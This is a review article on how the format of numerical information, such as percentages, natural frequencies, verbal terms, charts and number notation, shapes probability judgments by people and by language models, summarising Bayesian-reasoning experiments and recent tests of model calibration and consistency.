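# How information format shapes probability judgments by language models and the people who oversee them

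## What counts as a change of format, and how its effect is measured

A probability judgment is an estimate of how likely something is, or a choice that rests on such an estimate. People make these judgments constantly, and language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make them when asked whether a treatment is worth trying or how sure they are of an answer. The judgments should depend only on the facts, but they often also depend on how the facts are presented. Psychologists have studied this in people since the 1970s, and in the past few years researchers have run similar experiments on language models. A format effect is a change in judgment caused by how information is presented, beyond the variation that appears when the same presentation is repeated.

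Suppose a surgeon succeeds three times out of four with an operation. A leaflet could give the success rate as "75%", as "75 of every 100 patients", as the word "likely", as a pie chart with three quarters of the disc shaded, or as a list of the surgeon's last 20 operations, 15 of which succeeded. One can reasonably argue that all five should lead a patient to the same judgment. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman treated this as a basic requirement of rational choice, called description invariance. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects*, summarise it as the rule that a problem should get the same evaluation however it is described.

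Experiments often produce several judgments instead. Sometimes this is because people and models make mistakes. But the five versions of the leaflet contain slightly different information, so some of the disagreement may not be a mistake.

### Base rates, Bayes' rule and calibration

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives an example using American deaths. About 2.4 million of the 275 million Americans alive on 1 January 2000 died that year, which is 0.9%. Among the 16.6 million who were 75 or older, 1.36 million died, so the probability of dying given old age was 8.2%. The reverse probability, that someone who died was 75 or older, was 57%. A hurried reader can easily confuse these two probabilities because both relate age to death.

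The 0.9% in this example is a base rate: how common something is before anyone considers a test result or other evidence. Bayes' rule combines the base rate with the evidence. With H for the hypothesis (the patient is ill) and E for the evidence (the test is positive), it is

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / [P(H) × P(E | H) + P(not H) × P(E | not H)]

The probability of the hypothesis given the evidence is the share of all cases in which the hypothesis is true and the evidence appears, divided by the share of all cases in which the evidence appears.

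The base rate can matter more than the quality of the test. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave models scenarios in which a test catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. If 1% of the population has the condition, a positive result means an 8.3% chance of having it. For the same test, the chance is 50% at a base rate of 10% and 79% at a base rate of 30%. Questions of this type are useful for measuring error because they have a single right answer. The best known concerns mammography.

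Most real questions have no such answer to check against, so researchers measure calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out to be true. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance to each of a hundred events is well calibrated at 70% if about seventy of them happen. Checking this requires many cases with known outcomes.

Coherence requires only that a judge's answers to related questions fit together. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) distinguishes it from calibration. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) gives the example of someone who puts a fair coin at 0.6 for heads and 0.4 for tails, which is coherent but wrong. Checking coherence can expose a format effect even when the truth is unknown. If a model answers 60% to one version of a question and 50% to an exactly equivalent version, at least one answer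 is wrong.

### Where format enters

Format can vary at three points in a judgment. The input format is the form of the information the judge reads. The answer format is the form in which the judge must reply, such as a percentage, a score from 1 to 5, a yes or no, or a list of estimates. The display format is the form in which someone else then sees the answer.

The answer format can change a model's estimates, though researchers easily overlook it because it looks like bookkeeping. Jhang asked models how likely it was that Tomasz, a keen hiker who records birds, drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. Asked for one number, a model answered 2%. Asked for five estimates with a weight on each, it gave a list with a weighted average of 1.925%. These answers nearly agree, and one pair wouldn't be enough to show an effect. But in a later experiment on problems with known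 answers, asking for estimates with weights raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points compared with asking for the estimates alone. Using the weights to average a given list, rather than ignoring them, changed the error by only about 0.05 points. The increase therefore came almost entirely from the models giving different estimates when asked for weights.

Display format matters because of the overseer, the person who checks an AI system's outputs, responds to its alarms, or decides on its use from evaluation results. An overseer usually sees the last step of a process, but format effects from earlier steps can also reach them. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked models for advice on risky decisions, stating either the chance of success or the equivalent chance of failure. Three human raters, who did not know which wording had produced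 which answer, then scored how risky each answer made the action sound. The average was 3.24 out of 5 after the success wording and 3.51 after the failure wording. The input format changed how risky the models' advice sounded to human readers. A clean test of display format would give two groups of people the same answer in different formats.

The judges in these experiments are people and several types of model. A conversational model answers directly, while a reasoning model is trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models and found the conversational ones much more sensitive than the reasoning ones to how a gamble was presented. A vision-language model takes images as well as text, so it can judge from a chart.

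The effect of an input format can also depend on the answer format. Loza and Monadjemi (2026), in *How Do Artificial Agents Make Decisions in Light of Visual Data?*, gave vision-language models a chance of winning in different formats. When asked to state the probability, the models did best with pie and bar charts. When GPT-4o was asked whether to bet, its decisions were closest to rational with circle charts, icon arrays (grids of small symbols, some of them coloured) and plain text. The comparison is loose because the estimates pool four models and the bets come from only one. Still, it would be unwise to choose a chart for a decision-making system based only on a test of probability estimates.

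### Exact rewritings and formats that change the information

Some changes of format leave the information exactly the same, such as writing 60% as 0.6 or 0.5 as 1/2. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) builds a test from such changes. It generates each problem from a small program with an exact answer, then prints the quantities as decimals, fractions, percentages, number words or converted units. This guarantees that the versions are equivalent without anyone having to judge their meaning, so a model whose answer changes between them has made an error.

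The error can still be understandable, because two formats can carry the same information without being equally easy to use. *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Larkin and Simon, 1987) calls two representations informationally equivalent if a reader could construct each from the other. They are computationally equivalent only if, in addition, anything a reader can infer quickly and easily from one can be inferred as quickly and easily from the other. A table of coordinates and a graph of the same points are informationally equivalent, but a smooth curve that is easy to see in the graph is hard to find in the table. Larkin and Simon also stressed that the advantage comes from the operations a reader can perform, not from the notation. For example, people who speak essentially the same language can struggle with each other's newspapers if they learned different alphabets.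 Since a language model performs different operations from a person, there is good reason to doubt that a format that helps people will automatically help the model.

Other formats add or lose information, so different judgments can be correct. A record of past outcomes is the clearest case. Ge and colleagues describe a stated "70% chance of $100" and a history of 20 plays in which $100 came up 15 times as the same gamble, although 15 out of 20 is 75%. A 70% gamble produces exactly 15 wins in 20 plays about 18% of the time, and a 75% gamble does so about 20% of the time, so the record barely distinguishes them.

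What should a careful judge conclude from 15 successes in 20? Zhu and Griffiths use a standard formula, in their case to model how people form probabilities from a handful of mental samples, and it applies equally well to a written record:

estimate = (successes + β) / (trials + 2β)

Here β measures how strongly the judge leaned towards even odds beforehand. A judge who initially treats every probability as equally plausible has β = 1 and answers 16/22, or 73%. A judge with a stronger lean, β = 5, answers 20/30, or 67%. Neither has made a mistake, though both would have answered 75% had the leaflet stated that figure. The disagreement shrinks as the record grows, and for 750 successes in 1,000 trials both judges answer within half a percentage point of 75%. A record therefore shows how much evidence there is, which a bare percentage does not, but it doesn't give a definite value for the probability.

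Replacing a probability with a word like "likely" loses the exact number. To find out what such words mean to language models, researchers have to ask the models to translate them into numbers. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) had models convert each of eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", into a number between 0 and 100. If a writer means 75% by "likely" and a reader takes it as 65%, the gap comes from how they interpret the word, not from an error in judging the odds. A bar on a chart without a printed value loses less information, but a reader who judges its height by eye can recover the number only roughly.

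Pairs such as "60% chance of success" and "40% chance of failure" are harder to classify. They are logically equivalent, but Sher and McKenzie argue that they may still differ in information, because speakers choose their words for reasons. If two research teams have the same record, people are more likely to quote the success rate for a team that generally impresses them than for a weak one, so a listener can reasonably take the choice of wording as a hint about the team.

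Some experimental evidence supports this. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, tested sentences such as "Girls are just as good as boys at math", which states equality but implies that boys set the standard. Across two experiments with 1,593 people, those who were better at detecting such implications were also more likely to adopt them. In the first experiment, people whose judgments followed the implication had scored 80% on a test of that skill, compared with 70% for the others. The gap is modest and the sentences are about groups of people, so the findings support the case of probabilities only indirectly.

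The argument complicates tests on models. An experimenter who produces both wordings from a template intends no hint, but a model trained on human writing cannot distinguish this from a deliberate choice of wording. Zhang and colleagues sensibly had two people check every pair for extra evaluative cues, but such a check cannot remove a cue that lies in the choice of wording itself. The argument is only a partial defence of the models, because a patient who asks about a 40% failure rate may just be repeating the leaflet's wording.

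### Measuring the effect

To measure the effect of format, an experimenter presents the same facts in different formats and compares the resulting judgments. A model can be given each version in a separate query, so that it has no access to the others. People remember what they have read, so experimenters often randomly assign each person to one version, as Holmes and colleagues did. The comparison is then between groups, so it can't identify which individuals would have judged differently had they seen another version.

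The comparison also needs a baseline, because judges' answers vary even when the question stays the same. Language models usually pick each word partly at random. When Zhu and Griffiths put identical questions to four older models five times each, the answers varied most for events that the models put near 50% and least for those near 0 or 100%. People show the same pattern. A baseline taken from near-certain events would therefore understate the noise in the middle of the scale, where a small variation is most likely to change a decision.

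Zhang and colleagues measured such a baseline in a follow-up with three models and 32 invented decisions, asking for advice three times per wording. Recommendations differed in 7.12% of comparisons between two answers to the same wording, and in 34.32% of comparisons between an answer to the success wording and an answer to the failure wording. If wording made no difference, the two rates should be about equal, so the difference of roughly 27 percentage points is the format effect.

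For numerical answers the subtraction needs more care, since noise alone will produce a gap between two formats on almost every question. Potash gives a correction, devised for gaps between a model's direct answer and the answer implied by its own intermediate steps, that carries over to gaps between formats. Ask each question K times in each format and average the gap. Then

(persistent gap)² = average over questions of (mean gap)² − (variance of the gap between repeats) / K

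The last term is needed because the average of K answers still has 1/K of the noise variance of a single answer. Squaring the gaps keeps positive and negative ones from cancelling out, so the measure still captures an effect that raises some answers and lowers others.

The correction can change the conclusion about a model. In Potash's data, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same raw gap, 0.26 on the log-odds scale, or about six percentage points for probabilities near 50%. After correction, Gemini had a persistent gap of 0.28, while GLM's estimate fell to 0.11 with a margin of error that reached zero. GLM's gap came mostly from instability, which averaging several answers would reduce, whereas Gemini's persisted across repeats. Gemini's figure could rise because the raw gap is a plain average, while the corrected one is a root mean square over a subset of questions. Potash's repeats were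 three wordings of the same question, such as "What is the probability that" and "How likely is it that". Another researcher might count those as three formats, so anyone reporting a format effect has to say what they treated as noise.

One of the two main measures used in such experiments is the share of cases in which the recommendation changes. Zhang and colleagues let models answer yes, no or uncertain, and counted a change whenever a model answered the two wordings of a case differently. This measure doesn't require a correct answer, so it suits questions like whether to take a job. Because it treats a change from yes to uncertain the same as a reversal from yes to no, they counted full reversals separately.

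The other is the mean absolute error, for cases where the true probability is known:

mean absolute error = average of |judged probability − true probability|

In Loza and Monadjemi's chart-reading test, the mean absolute error was 0.083 (about 8 percentage points) for GPT-4o, the best of the four models, and 0.203 (about 20 points) for Granite3.2-Vision, the worst. This measure doesn't show that GPT-4o tended to read too low and Granite too high. It can also miss a format effect entirely. If the truth is 60% and a model answers 50% in one format and 70% in another, its error is ten points in both, though its answers differ by twenty.

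Atta-Duncan scores agreement across formats separately from correctness, since a model can give the same wrong answer to every version of a problem. That was rare in those tests, occurring in at most 0.3% of problems. A flaw in the software that extracted the models' answers caused far more trouble. The software did not recognise numbers written like 8.23 × 10³ and marked correct answers as failures, which accounted for most of the apparent broad collapse in the models' arithmetic.

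## Percentages and natural frequencies

Replacing percentages with counts of people is one of the most thoroughly studied format changes. Most of the research builds on a breast cancer screening problem that David Eddy made famous in 1982. In the version psychologists now use, 1% of 40-year-old women who attend routine screening have breast cancer. The probability of a positive mammogram is 80% for a woman who has cancer and 9.6% for a woman who does not. The task is to estimate how likely a woman who has just tested positive is to have cancer.

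The answer is 7.8%. Eddy reported that 95 of 100 physicians put it between 70% and 80%, according to *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues, 2015). Eddy thought the physicians had confused the chance of a positive test given cancer, which is 80%, with the chance of cancer given a positive test. Their answers took almost no account of how rare the disease is, an error psychologists call base-rate neglect.

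In 1995 the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage restated the problem in counts. Of every 1,000 women screened, 10 have breast cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 women without cancer, 95 also test positive. How many of the women who test positive have cancer?

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test | 8 | 95 | 103 |
| Negative test | 2 | 895 | 897 |
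| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The answer, 8 of 103, is in the top row. It is the test's positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct. It is low because healthy people outnumber ill people 99 to 1, so even a modest error rate produces more false positives than true ones. (The same arithmetic applies to AI monitors that watch for rare events.) Counts like these, which come from one population and keep the base rate visible, are called natural frequencies.

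### The steps that counts remove

With percentages, a solver needs five operations:

1 − 0.01 = 0.99

0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008

0.99 × 0.096 = 0.095

0.008 + 0.095 = 0.103

0.008 / 0.103 = 0.078

With counts, the solver adds 8 and 95 and answers "8 out of 103". Whoever prepared the counts has already done the subtraction and both multiplications. The 8 and the 95 also reflect the base rate, so a solver can forget that 10 in 1,000 women have cancer and still get the right answer. In the percentage version, the solver needs the 1% to calculate the answer correctly.

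Whole numbers alone don't achieve this. *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* (Ayal and Beyth-Marom, 2014) contrasts natural frequencies with normalised ones. In the normalised version, 10 out of 1,000 women have cancer, 800 out of 1,000 women with cancer test positive, and about 96 out of 1,000 women without cancer test positive. The 800 and the 96 come from two groups that have each been scaled to 1,000, so answering "800 out of 896", or 89%, ignores the base rate. The solver still has to factor it in, just as with percentages.

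The two versions of a problem are also not always exactly equivalent. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, used a problem about drunk drivers in which a 5% rate among 9,900 drivers became 500 drivers rather than 495. The correct answer was therefore 10% in one version and 9.9% in the other, which is harmless if the marking allows for it. More subtly, a reader could take "8 of the 10" as a record of ten actual patients, which would leave the true rate quite uncertain, like the surgeon's record of 20 operations. The counts in these problems are nearly always meant as what one would expect in the long run.

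### How much counts help people

In Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's original experiment, the share of correct answers rose from 16% with percentages to 46% with natural frequencies, according to *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* (Hoffrage, Hafenbrädl and Bouquet, 2015). *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, a literature review by Cui, Lo and Liu (2023), gives 22% and 48% for the same experiment, perhaps because it averages over more versions of the problems.

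Natural frequencies also helped physicians. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer asked 48 of them about a screening test for colon cancer, with a base rate of 0.3%, a 50% chance of detecting the disease and a 3% false positive rate. The probability that someone who tests positive has the disease is about 5%. One of the 24 physicians given percentages came close to that answer, compared with 16 of the 24 given natural frequencies. The groups were small, but chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large.

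Hoffrage, Hafenbrädl and Bouquet tested the two formats on business problems. They gave 259 management students and 181 executives two problems each, both in percentages or both in natural frequencies, and seven minutes to solve them. In one problem, supplier A provides 30% of a firm's material and supplier B provides the rest, and 15% of A's material and 10% of B's is defective. Participants had to find the chance that a defective item came from A, which is 45 out of 115, or 39%. They answered correctly 19.7% of the time with percentages and 38.8% of the time with natural frequencies. Most of the wrong answers were too low, whereas Eddy's physicians had answered far too high, so natural frequencies do more than correct overestimates.

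The best overall estimate comes from a 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs, which covered 35 articles and 226 performance measurements. On average, 4% of people solved Bayesian reasoning problems when the information was given as percentages and 24% did when it was given as natural frequencies, so about three quarters still failed with the better format.

Natural frequencies also help with problems beyond the simplest ones. Hoffrage and colleagues gave medical students problems with three possible test results, three possible diagnoses, or two or three tests. Natural frequencies raised the share of correct answers by an average of 37 percentage points. The method becomes impractical with many tests, though, because each additional yes-or-no test doubles the number of groups to count. With 20 tests, there would be more than two million groups.

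### Why most people still fail

Weber and colleagues asked 180 university students to solve one problem in percentages and one in natural frequencies, and to write down their calculations. The questions allowed an answer in either form. Students converted natural frequencies into probabilities before calculating in 49% of the problems that used natural frequencies. They converted percentages into natural frequencies in only 18% of the problems that used percentages.

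Across both problems, students who received counts and used them were right 61% of the time, while those who converted the counts to probabilities were right 9% of the time. Students who received percentages but worked in counts were right 53% of the time. The format students calculated in therefore mattered far more than the format they were given. Weber and colleagues attribute the conversion to schooling, because German students spend years calculating with probabilities, and a well-practised method can keep people from noticing an easier one.

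The 42 students training to teach at academic secondary schools solved 50% of the problems and the others solved 21%, yet the two groups used counts about equally often (32% and 35%). These results don't fit well with the explanation that the better mathematicians simply preferred counts, though that remains possible because the students chose their own methods.

Wording is another obstacle. In *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers*, Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich (2024) ran seven experiments with 4,909 adults, using screening problems from earlier research that they reworded without changing the numbers. In a problem about Down syndrome, for example, the standard text introduced true positives as "12 of every 15 such women". The new text named both groups in full and introduced the false positives with "In addition to those 12 women", which hints that the reader should add the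 two numbers.

In the first experiment, 3.4% of people answered correctly with percentages, 1.0% with counts in the standard wording, and 11.2% with counts in the improved wording, so counts gave an advantage only when the text was clear. In later experiments, the improved wording raised success with counts from 4% or less to between 9.6% and 27.6%. Arithmetic was not the main difficulty, since 87% of participants in the fifth experiment solved a separate arithmetic problem.

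The first experiment rewrote only the counts, so it can't show that counts are better than percentages when both are well worded. The sixth comes closer to that comparison because it improved the wording of both formats it tested. In that experiment, 22.7% of people solved the problem with natural frequencies and 4.3% with normalised ones. This suggests that people need both clear text and counts from a single population.

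These experiments also show why the scoring method matters. In the first one, almost nobody in either group was right, but the median answer was 53 percentage points from the truth with percentages and only 1.2 points away with counts in the standard wording. Many people given counts had repeated the base rate, "100 out of 10,000", which was close to the correct answer of 1.9%. They had ignored the test, which is the opposite of base-rate neglect, yet measuring average error makes natural frequencies look far better than percentages.

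Numeracy, or skill with numbers, matters in both formats. In their review *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (2026), Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson describe consistent links between numeracy and accuracy, and note that many less numerate people fail even with natural frequencies. In one of the studies they cover, less numerate people succeeded only when both the text and the numbers were as simple as possible. Sirota and colleagues cite a case in which pregnant women, their companions and midwives did no better with counts in a problem about prenatal screening, and none of the midwives answered correctly.

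### Trees, tables and training

A diagram could help people who struggle to see which groups the numbers describe. A tree diagram starts with all 1,000 women, splits them into 10 with cancer and 990 without, and then splits each branch by test result. A 2 × 2 table, like the one above, puts the same four groups in a grid. In McDowell and Jacobs's meta-analysis, adding a visual aid (a category that includes icon arrays) raised the success rate from 4% to 26% with percentages and from 24% to 47% with natural frequencies. Percentages with a visual aid worked about as well as natural frequencies without one, and natural frequencies with a visual aid worked best.

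Results for individual diagrams vary. Cui and colleagues describe one study in which only 20% of participants solved the mammography problem and visual aids did not significantly improve performance. Some participants found the diagrams confusing and relied on the text. Fenwick and colleagues report a study of advanced medical students who used double trees, which split the population by illness from one end and by test result from the other. These diagrams already contained the answer, so the students had to pick the right number rather than calculate it. With that help and their medical education, the format made little difference, and they found the right answer 73% of the time with percentages and 80% with counts.

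The advantage of counts can reverse when the question changes. In *How general is the natural frequency effect?*, Stegmüller, Binder and Krauss (2024) asked 335 students for joint probabilities, the chance that two things are both true, such as a woman having breast cancer and testing positive. When the information was in 2 × 2 tables, students did better with percentages than with counts. Two earlier studies had found the same pattern, with success rates of 96% for percentages and 79% for counts in one, and 78% and 52% in the other.

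Students probably did better with percentages in tables because the relevant cell already contains the answer, "1.6%". In a table of counts, that cell contains "160", and the student must also find the total to answer "160 out of 10,000". The marking may have widened the gap, since answers in counts had to match exactly while percentages could be slightly off. Students did better with counts in double trees, where they could read off the counts but had to calculate the percentage. The evidence for plain text was unclear, because the raw scores favoured counts but a statistical model that allowed for differences between students favoured percentages.

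Teaching people to use natural frequencies can make the benefits last. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer compared lessons on putting numbers into Bayes' rule with lessons on drawing trees or grids of counts. Immediately afterwards, about 60% of answers were correct in the first group and 75–90% in the second. Five weeks later, the rule group had fallen to around 20%, while the other group had kept its accuracy. But when the researchers offered a reward, the rule group stayed at about 70%, partly because some of its members practised. Fenwick and colleagues reasonably conclude that people can learn with percentages, but less easily. In one study, South Korean medical students answered about 86% of questions correctly after either kind of training.

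### Adapted minds or visible sets

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave an evolutionary explanation of why natural frequencies help, known as the ecological rationality account. They argued that people encountered risks as a series of events long before anyone invented percentages, so the mind's methods for judging risk take counts as input. They compared this to a calculator built for Arabic numerals, which can do the arithmetic but fails when the numbers are entered as Roman numerals.

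On the rival nested-sets account, counts help because they make it easy to see that the 8 women are among the 10, and the 10 among the 1,000. This explanation doesn't depend on people having evolved to reason with counts. If it is right, any other format that made these relations equally clear should help just as much.

Lewis and Keren compared two versions of a problem stated in counts, in an often-cited experiment that Ayal and Beyth-Marom describe. With natural frequencies 30% of people were right, but only 4% were with normalised frequencies, which are counts that express the same conditional information as ordinary percentages. This refutes the idea that stating a problem in whole numbers is enough, but Gigerenzer and Hoffrage had never claimed that. They had predicted in 1995 that normalised frequencies would be no better than percentages, so the experiment settles less of the dispute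 than it seems to.

Formats that show the sets without using frequencies are a better test. One such format describes a single person's "chances", divided up as a population would be. In a training study that Fenwick and colleagues review, students learned with diagrams and either chances or frequencies. Between 64% and 74% then answered correctly, and the data were five times as likely if the two kinds of training were equally good as if they differed. This result favours the nested-sets explanation, although students could have pictured the chances as people.

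Ayal and Beyth-Marom's own experiments suggest that a more general factor is the number of mental steps between the information and the answer. Their participants did better with frequencies only when the problem took a single step and the question also asked for a frequency. When the question concerned a group of a different size from the one in the data, they did better if asked for a probability. A figure of 7.8% applies to a group of any size, while "8 of 103" has to be rescaled.

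The results for joint probabilities fit this explanation too, since the format that left less calculation to do gave better results. On balance, the evidence favours the view that a format helps by making the sets clear and reducing the number of steps, over the view that the mind is specially adapted to counts. But the two accounts overlap, because Gigerenzer and Hoffrage also argued from the start that counts simplify the calculation, and none of these experiments tests what happened in human evolution.

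These explanations lead to different predictions about language models. Language models have no ancestral experience of counting events, so the evolutionary account gives no reason to expect counts to help them, except perhaps through human habits in the text they learn from. If counts help by saving calculation steps, they should help a model that makes multiplication errors but do little for one that doesn't.

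### Base-rate neglect in language models

*Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (2023) records ChatGPT's response to the mammography problem stated in natural frequencies. The model wrote out Bayes' theorem and converted the counts into probabilities, as half of Weber and colleagues' students did, instead of simply adding 8 and 95 to get the total number of positive tests. It also mistakenly added 8/1,000 to 95/990, as if both were shares of the same group, but this happened to change the final answer by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

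Li and Rui (2024), in *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, tested models on problems with and without all the numbers that Bayes' rule requires. When the problems included all of them, the best of the 15 models did very well, better than people. The next test gave only the base rate. In the problem, a panel had described 100 professors, 75 computer scientists and 25 from the humanities, or the reverse. The model read a description of one of them, Jason, and had to give the probability that he was a computer scientist.

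The description can mean whatever the model thinks it means, as long as it means the same thing in both versions. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is

odds after reading = odds from the base rate × strength of the evidence

The base rate gives odds of 3 to 1 in the first version and 1 to 3 in the second. The final odds should therefore be nine times as high in the first, whatever the description contains.

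Four of the six models tested were at or very close to this ratio when the description revealed nothing about Jason's field. When the description fitted the stereotype of a computer scientist, the ratios fell to between 1.2 and 2.6. GPT-4o, for instance, answered 78% when computer scientists were the majority and 74% when they were the minority. Li and Rui call these two modes of judgment, one that follows Bayes' rule and one that relies on how closely a person resembles a typical member of the group.

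They also compiled results from similar experiments on people, with groups of 70 and 30. For the computer science description, which evoked a stereotype, people's odds moved about 40% of the distance Bayes' rule requires on a logarithmic scale, while GPT-4o's moved about 10%. Only one of the six models did as well as people. For the uninformative description, people's odds moved just under half of the required distance, while most models' odds moved all of it.

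Small changes in wording could switch a model from one mode to the other. Asking it to "compute" rather than "indicate" the probability, or asking for the "posterior probability", made it work through Bayes' rule. These changes helped less when the models had to recall the base rate themselves. When asked directly, GPT-4o estimated that 2–4% of graduate students were in agricultural and veterinary science, but when it needed the same figure during a judgment, it used values between 10% and 30%. A practical lesson is to state the base rate in the prompt and ask for a calculation.

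General warnings about bias look less promising. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three models on a group of judgment tasks that included base-rate problems. Prompts meant to reduce bias lowered accuracy across the group by 4.4%. Because the group also covered other biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number, this is only indirect evidence about base rates.

The results of *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, September 2026) appear more reassuring. Vitali and Banaji told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman worked at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models estimated how likely each was to be the doctor, learned that one of the two had recently performed surgery, and estimated again. They also stated what share of doctors and what share of nurses perform surgery. Over 420 conversations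 per model, the second estimates were close to what Bayes' rule implies from the models' other answers.

This is a weak test of base rates, however. In at least 99% of cases, the models estimated that no nurses perform surgery. If so, the surgeon must be the doctor, and Bayes' rule gives 100% regardless of the base rate. When Claude had to state the shares first, all 210 of its later estimates were 100%. When that question came last, its median estimate was 95%. Evidently Claude did not fully apply its assumption about nurses until it had written it down. Question order had a similar but smaller effect on people.

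### Do natural frequencies help models?

All these experiments test whether models use base rates, but they don't test whether presenting information as counts makes them do so. Few studies directly compare percentages and natural frequencies in language models. Huang and colleagues describe Dasgupta and colleagues' 2022 work, which sometimes comes up in this context, as a study of how content affects reasoning with syllogisms, so it should not count as evidence here.

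Araya (2025), in *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases*, approached the question from a teaching perspective. The test was a children's puzzle in which a card is next to a cat 90% of the time. The cat lies 20% of the time when the card is next to it and 10% of the time when it isn't. The cat says the card is not next to it. In 100 such cases, the cat would say this falsely 18 times and truthfully 9 times, so the card is next to the cat in 18 of the 27 cases in which the cat says it isn't.

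Reasoning models did not explain the puzzle in natural frequencies unless the prompt told them to, and even then they did so inconsistently and tended to return to symbols. This makes the explanation harder for a pupil to follow, but doesn't necessarily make the model less accurate. The study used a single puzzle, always stated in percentages, so it can't show whether natural frequencies would have improved the answers.

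In November 2026 Jhang published a more direct test. It used 24 newly written scenarios, 20 of them in the main experiment, and presented each in percentages and in natural frequencies out of 10,000. The six model configurations ranged from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to Claude Sonnet 5.5. Jhang varied the base rate and measured how much each model's answers changed with it, as a slope on the log-odds scale. A slope of 1 means the answers change exactly as Bayes' rule requires, and 0 means the base rate has no effect on them.

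In Jhang's preliminary screening, models already scored near the maximum on structured problems of this kind, so any format has little room to improve accuracy. Jhang also points out that natural frequencies reduce the number of calculation steps. If a weaker model did better with them, the gain could come from easier arithmetic rather than a better grasp of the base rate. Adding a version with normalised frequencies would help separate these explanations, as it did in the experiments on people.

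The mammography problem is an especially poor test. It has been in print for more than 40 years, in both formats and with its solution, so a model can produce 7.8% from memory. Changing the numbers stops a model from recalling the answer, but it could still recall the method. Li and Rui suspect that models succeed on complete problems because they have learned the pattern from many statistics exercises. That method may not carry over to a medical file or a job application, where the base rate appears in passing and nothing signals that a calculation is needed. The models Li and Rui tested made errors on a task of this kind, and comparing percentages and counts there would be more informative than comparing them in another textbook problem.

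## How numbers and tables are written in a model's input

Replacing percentages with counts changes how much calculation is left to do. Writing 25% as 0.25 changes almost nothing for an educated adult, but a language model receives the two forms as different inputs and has to learn from its training text that they mean the same thing.

### How a model receives a number

Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are short strings such as a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a few digits. The tokenizer then replaces each token with its position in a fixed list. These positions are only labels, so the ones for "9" and "10" don't show that nine and ten are close together, and the model has to learn the sizes of numbers in training.

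Tokenizers cut numbers in different ways. Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, show that GPT-4o's tokenizer cuts 922,436.38 into 922, a comma, 436, a full stop and 38, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro's makes every digit a separate token. A tokenizer that works like GPT-4o's would cut four ways of writing a quarter like this:

| Written form | Tokens |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | "0", ".", "25" |
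| 25% | "25", "%" |
| 1/4 | "1", "/", "4" |
| one in four | "one", "in", "four" |

The first two forms share a token, and the other two have nothing in common with them or with each other.

Ni (2026) argues in *Numeracy in Large Language Models* that tokenization causes the well-known mistake of saying that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The numbers differ only in their last tokens, "11" and "9", and a model that compares those as whole numbers gets the order wrong. This explanation is plausible, but Ni does not test it. The same mistake could come from software version numbers in the training text, where 9.11 comes after 9.9.

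It is also unclear which way of splitting numbers into tokens is best. Ni favours single digits, but Reddy and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the number of tokens per digit rose. Earlier experiments cited by Atta-Duncan found that how digits are grouped affects arithmetic, so tokenization probably matters, but it is much harder to show that tokenization explains any particular error.

### The same quantity in different notations

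Atta-Duncan's test of equivalent notations contains 3,600 problems, each with a standard version and at least one rewritten version, for a total of 8,600 prompts. Atta-Duncan ran them on four open-weight models (which anyone can download) and tested one of the models at two levels of numerical precision, so the results cover five systems.

The systems answered between 96.9% and 99.6% of the standard versions correctly. The share of problems they got right in every version was lower, between 84.8% and 98.1%. Some drop is inevitable because more versions mean more chances to slip. A system that made random errors on 0.5% of prompts, whatever the notation, would get every version right for about 98.8% of problems. Most of the observed drops are larger than that, and they are concentrated in a few notations:

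| Rewriting | Example | Accuracy lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 0.25 → 25% | −0.4 to 1.4 |
| Number word | 12 → twelve | −0.3 to 0.3 |
| Fraction | 0.5 → 1/2 | −0.2 to 9.3 |
| Scientific notation | 8230 → 8.23 × 10³ | 0 to 11.3 |
| Smaller unit | 2 m → 200 cm | −0.4 to 28.1 |

These figures come from the corrected grading program. Fixing the flaw raised measured accuracy on scientific notation from 0.5–34.7% to 88.6–99.6%. Most of the remaining losses were not arithmetic errors. The two systems with the largest losses often reached the limit on answer length, and at least 98.6% of the answers they finished were correct.

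The unit errors were real mistakes. For example, when asked for the total length in metres of 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long, Mistral Small 4 correctly calculated 3,630 centimetres but then answered "3630 meters". Of its 301 errors on converted units, 265 were wrong by an exact power of ten.

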